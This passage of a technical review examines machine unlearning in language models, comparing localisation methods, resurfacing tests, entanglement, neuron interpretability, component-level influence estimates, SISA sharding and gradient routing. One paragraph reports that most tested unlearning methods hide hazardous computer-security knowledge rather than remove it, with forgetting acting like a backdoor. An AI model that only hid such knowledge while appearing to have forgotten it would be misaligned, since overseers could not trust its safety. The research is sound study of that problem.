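For the resurfacing test, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on questions about other people whose details it had memorised. This training changed only the last two layers, which contained no planted weights. They then prompted each model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had at least one detail leaked.

Many email addresses resurfaced after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO and OracleGrad were equally resistant. Boglioni and colleagues take the email result as a sign that precise edits erase knowledge instead of hiding it.

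Another explanation is possible. The table shows how much knowledge remained in the model after each method was applied and before the resurfacing test began, measured as the percentage of answer tokens the model still predicted correctly.

| Detail | OracleGrad, 1B | SimNPO, 1B | OracleGrad, 7B | SimNPO, 7B | Resisted resurfacing better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.6 | 17.7 | 1.6 | 9.8 | OracleGrad |
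| Phone number | 6.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 1.1 | Neither |
| Driver's licence number | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Neither |

Email addresses were the only details that resurfaced less often after OracleGrad than after SimNPO, and SimNPO had also removed them less thoroughly in the first place. OracleGrad's advantage may therefore come from removing more of the addresses rather than from changing the right weights. The phone numbers are weak evidence that changing the right weights does help, since OracleGrad left more of them in the model and yet they resurfaced no more often than after SimNPO.

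The results for MemFlex are inconclusive about whether editing the planted weights improves unlearning. MemFlex also combines a forget loss with a retain loss, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it left 1.6% of email tokens, the same share as OracleGrad. If the report that many email addresses resurfaced after MemFlex covers that model, the comparison favours editing the planted weights. But no phone numbers resurfaced after MemFlex in the same model, even though its edits missed the planted weights. Boglioni and colleagues do not explain this exception.

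#### The missing controls

OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in their loss, in how many weights they can change and in which weights those are. Any of these could account for a difference in the results. Running Gradient Difference on a random set of weights of the same size would isolate the effect of location. LACUNA includes neither that run nor one that applies Gradient Difference to the whole model. The random masks in its appendix only determine where the details were planted.

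### Why the two planted experiments seem to conflict

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from editing the planted region, while Boglioni and colleagues concluded that precise edits make unlearning more robust. The most important difference is that Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention immediately after unlearning and did not run a resurfacing test.

Such a measure cannot detect that, when only the other region could change, the planted vectors kept exactly the values that training on the forget set had given them. The model stopped giving the answers because other vectors counteracted the planted ones. Restoring the other region to its original values would bring back all the forgotten knowledge.

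The earlier example of Anna's number shows how this could affect resurfacing. The score for the correct digit was p × q + r, with p = 1, q = 2 and r = 0, and setting either q to 0 or r to −2 brings it to 0. If later training on other material raises r by 1, the score becomes 1 in both cases. With q set to 0, this is a general increase that has nothing to do with Anna, whereas with r set to −2, half of the original score for her digit has returned because r no longer fully cancels p × q. If later training instead moves r from −2 back to 0, the model gives her number as confidently as it did before the edit.

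Both findings could be true. Editing other weights may hide the knowledge as well as editing the weights where it was planted, with no greater loss elsewhere, and still leave it easier to recover. The experiment by Lee and colleagues counts against the premise that editing the right location spares more of what the model should keep. LACUNA bears on the premise that changing the right weights removes the knowledge, but its evidence is only suggestive because it lacks a comparison with a random set of weights of the same size.

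The two experiments also planted knowledge in different units. One used value vectors, which other value vectors in the same layer can easily cancel. LACUNA used individual weights scattered across attention and feed-forward matrices. This might make the knowledge harder to counteract by changing other weights, but no one has tested this. SimNPO suppressed most of the planted details while changing weights almost indiscriminately, which suggests that counteracting them was not very hard.

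How the models were trained may matter more. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on a few hundred questions about invented authors, and the forget set was the last thing the model learned. Boglioni and colleagues continued pretraining on a mixture of 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text and 3.4 billion tokens of personal details and questions about them. The ordinary text could change every weight, so other parts of the model could adapt to the planted knowledge, and the weights where it was planted could acquire other uses. These changes could help or hurt unlearning.

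### An experiment that would decide

The LACUNA models are a good starting point, because Boglioni and colleagues have released both the models and the locations of the planted weights. A researcher could apply one loss, such as Gradient Difference, to the same model under three conditions:

- Only the planted weights of the forget groups can change, which is 15% of the eligible weights.
- Only a random 15% can change, drawn from the 70% in which no one's details were planted.
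- Every eligible weight can change.

The researcher should tune the learning rate separately for each condition and stop each run at the same level of forgetting. Otherwise, a difference in resurfacing might again reflect how much the model had forgotten before the test. The retain set should include the same type of detail as the forget set, but about other people, so that the experiment also measures damage to similar knowledge.

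The resurfacing test should then train the whole model, not just its last two layers, on material that does not contain the forgotten details. It also needs a comparison model that went through the same training without the people in the forget set. Some email addresses are easy to guess from a person's name, and the comparison would show how many appear even in a model that never learned them. Repeating everything with several planted and random sets would show how much the results depend on chance.

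If editing the planted weights prevented resurfacing better than editing random ones, better localisation methods would be worth developing even if the immediate trade-off stayed the same. If both worked equally well and better than editing the whole model, the benefit would come from changing fewer weights, and developers could skip localisation. If all three worked equally well, using a mask would not help prevent resurfacing.

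None of these results would establish the premise that a limited set of weights holds the knowledge, because planting makes it true by design.

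## Knowledge that shares weights with other knowledge

Training Anna's phone number into chosen weights determines where the number is stored, but those weights can still serve other purposes. Entanglement is the degree to which the knowledge a developer wants to remove shares weights, or directions in the hidden state, with the knowledge they want to keep.

Entanglement differs from spread, which is how many weights hold the knowledge. Suppose a feed-forward layer has two neurons, and a colleague, Ben, has the number 555-0177. After "555-", the right next digit is 0 for both Anna and Ben. The table shows how much each neuron adds to the score for 0 in two versions of the layer.

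| Version | Anna, neuron 1 | Anna, neuron 2 | Ben, neuron 1 | Ben, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread but separate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Confined but entangled | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the spread version, Anna's digit is stored across the whole layer and Ben's is stored elsewhere, so the developer can set both of the layer's value vectors to zero without affecting Ben's. In the confined version, a perfect localisation method would select only neuron 1, but deleting that neuron's value vector would also remove Ben's digit.

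Editing a single weight instead of the whole neuron sometimes helps. Suppose the function f leaves positive numbers unchanged, neuron 1 has the key (1, 1), and the incoming vectors are (1, 0) for Anna and (0, 1) for Ben. Both vectors produce an activation of 1. Setting the key's first entry to 0 switches the neuron off for Anna and leaves Ben's activation at 1. This works because the two facts share the neuron but not all of its weights.

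This works only because the two incoming vectors are orthogonal. If Ben's vector were (1, 0.1), the same edit would cut his activation from 1.1 to 0.1. Changing the key to (0, 11) would restore it, but would also raise the response to an unrelated input of (0, 1) from 1 to 11. When hidden states are similar, separating them takes larger weight changes, which alter the responses to other inputs more.

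### Models trained with different degrees of separation

Researchers have long expected entanglement to make unlearning more damaging. Earlier tests kept the model fixed and varied the data or the unlearning algorithm, so those changes, rather than entanglement, could have caused the differences in damage. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) varied the model instead.

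The experiment used six models, each with 254 million parameters, trained on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget set was every article classified as biology, about 3.7% of the tokens. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an "adjacent" set, which was never used for training during unlearning. The remaining articles formed the retain set.

The researchers used selective gradient masking to separate biology from other knowledge. This training method steers what the model learns from chosen articles into a small reserved set of weights. They trained one model without it and the others with it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They left the reserved weights in place afterwards, and the unlearning methods used no information about them.

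To check that the models really differed, Wybitul and colleagues compared hidden states. For each pair of topics they sampled 1,024 test passages, averaged the final layer's hidden states over each passage, and scaled every average to length 1. This gave one cloud of points per topic, and they measured the distance between clouds in three ways:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the separation between them.
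- Maximum mean discrepancy maps the points into a space where differences in the shape of the clouds also show up as differences in their averages, then takes the squared distance between the averages.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and measures how far the points of one would have to move along each line to match the other.

All three showed biology moving away from the other topics as masking increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. The retain and adjacent sets also drifted apart, but only a quarter to a third as much. The researchers suspect this happened because articles on medicine and chemistry contain unlabelled biology.

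They then applied three unlearning methods and compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the typical probability of a true token had fallen by about a third. With WGA, retain loss rose about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the model trained without masking. The ratio was about the same with RMU, but RMU raised retain loss so little in every model that the absolute difference was tiny. One exception was the model with 20% masking, which did about as well under RMU as the most separated models.

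The third method, weight divergence regularisation, trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. With this method, the cost was only about 1.3 times lower, and the error ranges overlapped. The benefit may have been small because the method's loss never uses the forget set, so it can't directly exploit a separation between biology and the rest.

The adjacent topics are a harder test, because a developer who removes knowledge of dangerous viruses would usually want to keep medical knowledge. With WGA, the damage to these topics was again about four times lower in the most separated models. Weight divergence regularisation gave the same ordering, but the differences between models were small. RMU gave no clear ordering.

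Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, since the training procedure may have altered other properties of the models. Location is an obvious candidate, because masking concentrates biology in the reserved weights. The models with more separate hidden states therefore probably also held biology more compactly, and the experiment doesn't show which difference reduced the damage. The evidence for a graded effect is also weaker than six models suggest, because the team trained only one model per level and the results under WGA fell into two groups, one with up to 40% masking and the other with at least 60%.

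Still, the same data and algorithms did much less damage in some models than in others. This is good reason to think that a developer's difficulties with unlearning come partly from how the model was trained, and it shifts attention to what makes knowledge entangled.

### How the training text ties facts together

One likely cause of this sharing is how the training text groups facts. A staff page might put Anna's job, room and phone number in one sentence: "Anna, who runs the archive from room 12, is on 555-0142." Or it might give each fact its own sentence. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* found that unlearning works better when the model was trained on the second kind of text.

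The researchers used 862 facts about the family and background of 100 invented people. They fine-tuned models on these facts, varying only how the text presented them, and then tried to remove 100 randomly chosen facts. Their score is the area under a trade-off curve that plots the knowledge the model should lose against the knowledge it should keep, both measured relative to their starting levels. A score of 0.5 means the model loses both at the same rate, and higher is better. The table gives the results for gradient ascent using one new wording of each fact.

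| Training text | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact, one wording | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Three wordings for the forget facts only | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Three wordings for the retain facts only | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Three wordings for every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Paragraphs that weave a person's facts together | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| The same paragraphs, removing everything about ten people | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
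| Paragraphs with a separate sentence for each fact | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Gradient ascent was almost useless after training on paragraphs that combined several facts in a sentence, because the models lost the facts they should have kept about as fast as the targets. Giving each fact its own sentence within the paragraph recovered most of the lost performance in Llama2 and Gemma2. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the forget set is identical. Removing everything about ten people also worked better than removing single facts from paragraphs with combined facts, but that comparison changed the forget set too.

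A retain term did not solve the problem. With Gradient Difference, Llama2 scored 0.56 on the woven paragraphs and 0.62 on those with separate sentences.

Facts to be unlearned were harder to remove when they appeared in three wordings, but those facts also appeared three times as often, so this may be the frequency effect that Krishnan and colleagues found. But rewording every fact helped slightly overall, which the researchers attribute to the model storing facts in a more organised way when their wording varies.

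The study suggests that overlapping wording in the woven paragraphs leads the model to learn the facts together, possibly by attaching them all to the person's name. The researchers did not look inside the models, so the study shows that the text affects unlearning, but not that it does so through shared weights. They tested only fine-tuned models.

A developer could use the result by splitting training text into separate statements. The researchers argue that developers can't simply leave the unwanted information out of training, because removal requests usually arrive after release and are hard to predict. For example, one celebrity may want family details removed, while another is happy for them to stay. Rewriting text in advance is plausible for a fine-tuning set of staff records, but it would be a very large job for trillions of tokens of web text, and there is no evidence yet that it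 works at that scale.

### Whether a neuron is a sensible unit to edit

Many localisation methods select neurons. If a neuron typically does several unrelated jobs, editing it for the sake of one will damage the others.

The standard view has been that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Anthropic (2023) described them this way and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. One neuron in an image model, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons, in combinations that rarely interfere. This view is a large part of why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

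In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata had helped find the original example of superposition in an image model. The essay examines each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

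On this account, a neuron that seems to mix concepts usually started with one concept and expanded to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes.

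*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), studied a different Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of neurons, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

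*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

#### One concept can serve many facts

These findings are of limited help for unlearning, because a model can use a neuron with a single concept to recall many facts. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1-8B that adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is a single concept, so it does not count against the 1% figure. But a developer who deleted the neuron to remove knowledge of hacking tools could also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel.

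The neuron shared by Anna and Ben is the same kind of case. Its job, adding the digit 0 to a phone number, is coherent, but everyone whose number has a 0 in that place shares the neuron. Similar texts sharing a coherent job might also explain why switching off the neurons for one postal address harmed the model's recall of other addresses in the experiments of Chang, Thomason and Jia.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that models probably use superposition in the residual stream but probably not in feed-forward neurons, and discusses how they then store more facts than they have neurons. However they do it, models that store this many facts cannot reserve a neuron for each one.

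Facts are also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. The number involved seems to grow with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

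So the neuron looks like a poor unit for removing a single phone number, whichever side is right about superposition. It may suit a broad target better, if some neurons respond only to the unwanted topic. If Cammarata is right, a developer could also predict some of an edit's side effects by checking what else the neuron does. If neurons respond to arbitrary mixtures instead, the developer would have to find those side effects by testing.

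Readable neurons can also help to check an edit afterwards. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap took public models that other researchers had trained to forget the computer-security material in WMDP, and compared their neurons with the same neurons in the original models. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where the forgetting carried over to new questions, it seemed to work like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes the model's behaviour in response to a trigger. In Anna's case, a neuron could respond to her name by suppressing the digits.

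## Tracing a training example's effect to particular components

Developers use influence estimates to find the pages from which the model learned Anna's phone number, and localisation methods to find the weights that store it. The influence formula can connect the two. It estimates a page's effect on the model as a vector with one entry per weight, which attribution methods normally condense into a single score for one output. A developer can instead sum the entries within each layer, attention head or neuron to see which parts of the network the page affected.

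### Splitting the estimate

For a page z and an output f, Grosse and colleagues write the influence score as a sum over layers:

influence of z on f ≈ −Σ_l ∇_l fᵀ (G_l + λI)⁻¹ ∇_l ℓ(z)

Here ∇_l is the gradient with respect to the weights in layer l, and G_l is the curvature matrix for those weights. A positive score means that the page raises f. The score splits into one term per layer because EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. With the full curvature matrix, the estimated change in one layer would also depend on the gradients in the others.

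In the earlier three-weight example, the score for the right digit was p × q + r, with p = 1 in a head that copies names, q = 2 in a value vector and r = 0 in an unrelated part of the model. Suppose the training loss has 100 times as much curvature along p and r as along q, because many other texts depend on p and r. The table gives the formula's results, up to a common factor.

| Weight | Slope of the score | Curvature | Estimated change in the weight | Contribution to the score |
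|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

About 95% of the effect falls on q. Recalling the digit depends just as much on p, but training on the page would barely change p. The split therefore estimates which weights training changed, and these may not include every weight the model uses for recall. The split also depends on a good estimate of the curvature, without which the contributions would be 4, 1 and 1, with p's the largest.

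Like any influence estimate, the split describes the effect of a small change to the finished model, not what happened when the model trained on the page. A developer who still has a copy of the model from before it learned the fact can test the changed weights directly. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) does this for fine-tuning by swapping chosen weight matrices from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one while it generates text. Causal tracing swaps hidden states instead of weights, so it tests recall.

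Some evidence suggests that the weights changed in training differ in practice from those used in recall. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reproduced the effects of fine-tuning in a toy model of memory, and its results support the view that learning new facts mostly alters the feed-forward blocks. If so, an attention head that copies Anna's name could be essential for recalling her number even though learning the number hardly changed the head.

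### Influence by layer

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues measured how the influence of training sequences is divided among the layers of a 52-billion-parameter model. They grouped the layers into nine blocks and examined the 500 most influential sequences for each of 50 queries. Averaged over all these sequences, influence was spread nearly evenly across the layers.

Individual queries showed different patterns. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for memorised quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. For role-playing queries, such as one about a superintelligent AI, influence was mostly in the middle layers, with some in the lowest and highest layers. A model with 810 million parameters showed similar but less consistent patterns.

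The team also took the 10,000 most influential sequences for a query and ranked them again using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. One query asked the model to complete "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". The top passages for the lower and upper thirds both named the index. The top passage for the middle third discussed other economic indicators, such as consumer confidence and the trade deficit, without naming it. In general, the top passages shared wording with the answer when ranked using the lowest or highest layers, and shared its theme when ranked using the middle layers.

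These estimates cover only feed-forward weights, so an attention head like the one that contains p could not have appeared in the results, however much training changed it.

A phone number is more like a memorised quotation than a theme, so the results suggest looking for Anna's number in the upper layers. Causal tracing has pointed to the middle layers for facts, and the probes that Guo and colleagues trained on athletes' sports pointed to early layers. The three methods measure different things and need not agree, but together they don't clearly show a developer which layers to edit.

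The choice of layers also affects which examples seem influential. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, fine-tuned models on classification data with deliberately wrong labels, then scored the training examples separately for each group of layers. For each set of scores, they removed the 30% of examples ranked most harmful and retrained. Scores from different groups of layers correlated only weakly. For Mistral 7B, accuracy was 10–15% higher after filtering with the best layers (usually early or middle attention layers) than with the worst (usually the output layer).

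That ranking depends partly on how the scores are combined. When Vitel and Chhabra replaced averaging with a voting scheme, the output layer rose from 12th place to 1st for one influence method on Mistral. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, no choice of layers beat removing examples at random. They were looking for mislabelled examples, so the best layers for tracing a fact could differ.

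### From one component back to its training data

The same calculation can start from a component and find the examples that shaped it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested this on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text. If "Anna Berg" has already appeared in a text and "Anna" appears again, an induction head makes "Berg" more likely. Their method has four steps:

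1. Choose a component and a measure of how well it does its job, and find the period of training in which that measure rises sharply.
2. Compute gradients and curvature for that component's weights alone. An induction head has four weight matrices. For a neuron, the weights would be its key and value vectors.
3. Replace the usual test loss with a probe, a function that measures the component's job. For an induction head, the researchers gave the model random tokens that repeat, and measured how strongly the head's own output favoured the token that had followed last time.
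4. Score every training sample from the chosen period.

With c for the component's weights and g for the probe, the score is

influence of z on the component = −∇_c gᵀ H_c⁻¹ ∇_c ℓ(z)

A positive score means that the sample strengthens the component. H_c is the curvature for the component's weights alone, which EK-FAC approximates.

The highest-scoring samples for induction heads were full of repetition, and included XML files, LaTeX documents and strings of apparent garbage such as "AczgAczgAczg". Samples that scored highly for one induction head also scored highly for others, but scored about ten times lower for most other kinds of head.

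#### Retraining without the influential samples

Chen and colleagues checked the scores by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They ignored the gradients of the highest-scoring samples, up to about 10% of the samples seen while the induction heads formed. This delayed or weakened the heads, whereas ignoring the same number of random samples made almost no difference. Repeating the influential samples made the heads form sooner. The method gave similar results for heads that attend to the previous token.

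Delaying the formation of the induction heads also weakened the models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text. This suggests that a developer could slow the growth of an ability by removing data that strengthens one of the components behind it.

But the induction heads eventually reached about the same strength with or without the influential samples. They also continued to develop when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in the period. Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads build up steadily from the whole training set, and that the influential samples mainly affect how fast they form.

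Deleting influential data may therefore only delay a mechanism's formation. Repetition occurs in nearly all text, so the model can still learn the same skill from the remaining data, but more slowly. A developer who retrains without the influential samples and tests the model too early could wrongly conclude that the deletion prevented the mechanism from forming.

The effect of deleting training examples depends on what the model can still learn from the remaining data. The deletions by Dai and colleagues lowered accuracy on grammar after retraining, perhaps because a corpus of about 2.4 million sentences was too small for the models to recover. Few pages contain Anna's number, so deleting all of them is much more likely to keep it out of the model.

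#### Limits of the method

The score covers only a sample's direct effect on the chosen component. An induction head relies on earlier heads that attend to the previous token, so a sample could also help it indirectly by strengthening those heads. Chen and colleagues left out indirect effects because they could not cleanly separate them from direct ones.

In larger models, the component that performs a function may change during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head initially worked as an induction head but later stopped, and other heads seemed to take over its role. Removing the data that supports one head might therefore only shift its role to other heads.

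The team ran the calculation on a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 384 GPU-hours, but at that size they only inspected the top-ranked samples and did no retraining tests. They also describe how to apply the method to neurons but report no retraining test of that application. It remains unknown whether the method could find the pages that trained a neuron to produce Anna's digits.

The method also needs a component whose job is already clear. To study broader behaviour, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, 2026) first built a linear formula that uses 75 sparse-autoencoder features to predict how readily a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refuses a request. They then took one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples and measured how each step changed the formula's coefficients. An example can change them by altering the features or the tendency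 to refuse.

Many examples affected features that they were not meant to affect. Retraining without the examples whose main effect was unintended improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all examples. However, the formula is only a rough guide to the model's behavior. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

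### The case for studying data and components together

Liu and colleagues called in 2024 for studying data and components together. The best reason to do so is that searching only one of them doesn't show what a particular page changed in the model. A list of influential pages doesn't identify the weights to edit, and a list of neurons active during recall may include neurons that the page didn't change. Splitting an influence estimate by component addresses both problems, and Mechanistic Data Attribution shows that an estimate for one component can correctly predict the effects of retraining.

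The benefit for unlearning is less certain. Even a perfect map of the changed weights may not improve the trade-off between forgetting and retention, since Lee and colleagues found that editing planted value vectors worked no better than editing others. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence usually spreads across the whole network, so editing only a few layers could leave much of a page's effect in place.

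#### Would fewer weights mean smaller errors?

Liu and colleagues also conjectured that influence estimates would be more accurate if developers restricted them to the weights that matter for unlearning. There is good reason to expect some improvement, because the Hessian for a small set of weights can be inverted without the approximations that larger sets require. For example, in a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, a neuron's key and value vectors contain 8,192 weights, so their Hessian has only about 67 million entries.

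The restriction adds its own error because it holds every other weight fixed. Suppose a model has two weights, with a curvature of 1 along each and an interaction of 0.9 between them. The gradient of a forget example is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. Ignoring the factor 1/N, the full formula changes the first weight by about 5.3 and the second by about −4.7. With the second weight fixed, the first changes by only 1, which is exact only if no other weight can change.

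Agarwal and colleagues came closest to testing the conjecture in 2025 with SIMU, which they designed to limit the effect of errors in the Hessian. SIMU builds on SOUL, an earlier method that replaces the single influence update with many small steps, each scaled by an estimate of the curvature. SIMU takes the same steps but changes only the attention layers and selected feed-forward neurons. The table shows the percentage of TOFU answers that exactly matched the originals under each method.

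| Model and method | Neurons that could change | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, SOUL | all | 10.25% | 72.25% |
| LLaMA2-7B, SIMU | 0.6% | 20% | 78% |
| OLMo-1B, SOUL | all | 22.75% | 78% |
| OLMo-1B, SIMU | 90% | 10.25% | 75.5% |

In LLaMA2, SIMU retained more but forgot less, and the overall scores were almost identical (both about 0.796). In OLMo, it forgot more and retained slightly less, but the mask let 90% of the neurons change, so this was a weak test of localisation. SIMU did better on LUME, a benchmark that includes invented personal details. It raised LLaMA2's overall score from 0.607 to 0.659, improving both forgetting and retention, while changing only 1.4% of the neurons.

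Agarwal and colleagues say their results support the idea that targeted updates reduce the impact of approximation errors. But they measured forgetting and retention, not the errors, and did not compare the selected neurons with a random set of the same size. They also found that including neurons important to both the forget and retain sets worked slightly better than excluding them. This would be surprising if the gains came from isolating the forgotten material.

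Developers can also reduce the error by improving the curvature estimate. SOUL treats each weight separately, as if the interaction in the two-weight example were zero. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) instead uses K-FAC, the simpler method on which EK-FAC builds, to capture interactions between weights in the same matrix. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) also uses K-FAC, and restricts the directions in which the weights may move. Its solution holds only near the current weights, so the method must rebuild the estimate after each update.

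A direct test of the conjecture would require retraining without the forget set in two ways. Retraining only the selected weights would reveal errors in the calculation itself, and retraining every weight would also show how much is missed by restricting changes to the selected ones. Small models would make both feasible, as they did for the induction-head experiments.

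## Fixing the location during training

Localisation methods search a trained model for the weights that hold a piece of knowledge. A developer who controls training can avoid this search by deciding in advance which weights each example may change. The developer can later remove an example's effect by deleting or retraining those weights.

### Sharding the data

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea in 2019 to address the problem that every training update depends on the ones before it. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), divides the data into S shards and trains a separate model on each. To classify an input, the system runs all S models and takes a majority vote or averages their predictions. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

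Dividing each shard into slices reduces retraining further. Each model trains first on one slice, then on two, and so on until it has trained on the whole shard. The program saves the weights before adding each slice. After a deletion request, training restarts from the weights saved just before the slice containing the deleted example was added.

Take a million examples in 20 shards of 50,000. Retraining one model takes about 5% of the computation of retraining on everything. With R slices per shard, the share of that model's training that the developer has to repeat is, on average,

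2/3 + 1/(3R)

The share is more than half because the late stages use the most data, and most deletions require repeating them. With 50 slices it is about 0.673, so one deletion takes about 3.4% of the computation of full retraining, which makes it roughly 30 times faster.

The saving shrinks quickly when requests arrive in batches. On average, K random requests affect a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ of the S shards. With 20 shards, that is about a third for 8 requests and 95% for 60. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saved time only when the number of requests was less than three times the number of shards. The four web pages with the woman's phone number would most likely fall into four different shards, unless the developer found the copies beforehand and put them in the same one.

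The original experiments used 20 shards of 50 slices each. On Purchase, a simple dataset of shopping records, SISA handled 8 deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photographs, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true category is among the model's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 points because each model was trained on too few pictures of each category. Starting from a model pretrained on public images made the drop in accuracy much smaller, but then SISA can't delete anything learned from those images.

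SISA's results are now mainly of historical interest. Twenty language models, each trained on a twentieth of the corpus, would be a poor substitute for one trained on all of it, and every answer would require running all twenty. SISA's advantage is that deletion is exact, since the new model has never trained on the deleted example. Most later designs give up that guarantee to keep a single model.

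### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) keeps one model and controls which parts of it each example can change. The model processes the text as usual, but when the training program computes the gradients, it multiplies some of them by a mask that depends on the example. A mask value of 1 lets an update through, and 0 blocks it.

One way to make a topic removable is to add extra neurons to some layers, direct the updates from text on that topic mainly into those neurons, and delete them after training. A little further training on other text then repairs some of the damage from the deletion.

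Routing was tested on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the data. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more than retraining without the labelled ones did, even after the model had trained again on 64 forget stories. Routing also made the model perform worse on the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

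A second test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA". Deleting the reserved neurons at first raised the loss on ordinary web text even more than the loss on virology text. After the model was repaired with ordinary text and retrained on two virology passages, its loss was 0.182 above the original level on virology and 0.032 above it on ordinary text. The final effect was therefore selective but modest.

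### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method. They reserved a small part of every layer for the target topic, for example, one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons. The label on each training text determines which weights that text can change.

| Text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Change | Stay fixed, because the program sets their gradients to zero |
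| Labelled as safe | Stay fixed, because the program sets them to zero while the model reads the text | Change |
| Unlabelled | Change | Change |

Training on the safe text teaches the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer removes the topic by permanently setting those weights to zero.

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients that pass through the neurons' activations, which also distorts the updates to earlier layers. Shilov and colleagues computed all the gradients normally and discarded the unwanted ones just before the update. In their tests, this removed more of the target and did less damage to the rest. Wybitul and colleagues used the same procedure to vary entanglement, and Boglioni and colleagues used a related one to plant personal details in LACUNA.

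### Absorption

A developer with complete labels could filter out the target text before training. Routing is more useful when some of the target text has no label, because the model still seems to store much of what it learns from the unlabelled text in the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that labelled text first creates features in the reserved weights that also help predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less for the other weights to learn.

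Suppose the score for the correct digit of the woman's number is a + b, where a is a reserved weight and b is a shared one, and training pushes the score towards 2. Labelled pages have already raised a to 1.8. Training on an unlabelled page can then add only 0.2, and if the two weights share this equally, b rises from 0 to 0.1. Setting a to zero leaves a score of 0.1. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled pages and trained an ordinary model, the unlabelled page could have raised the score all the way to 2.

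The order of the pages matters in this example. If the unlabelled page comes first, a and b each rise to 1, and later labelled pages cannot lower b. In real training, labelled and unlabelled text are mixed, so training will store some of the target in the shared weights before the reserved weights have learned it.

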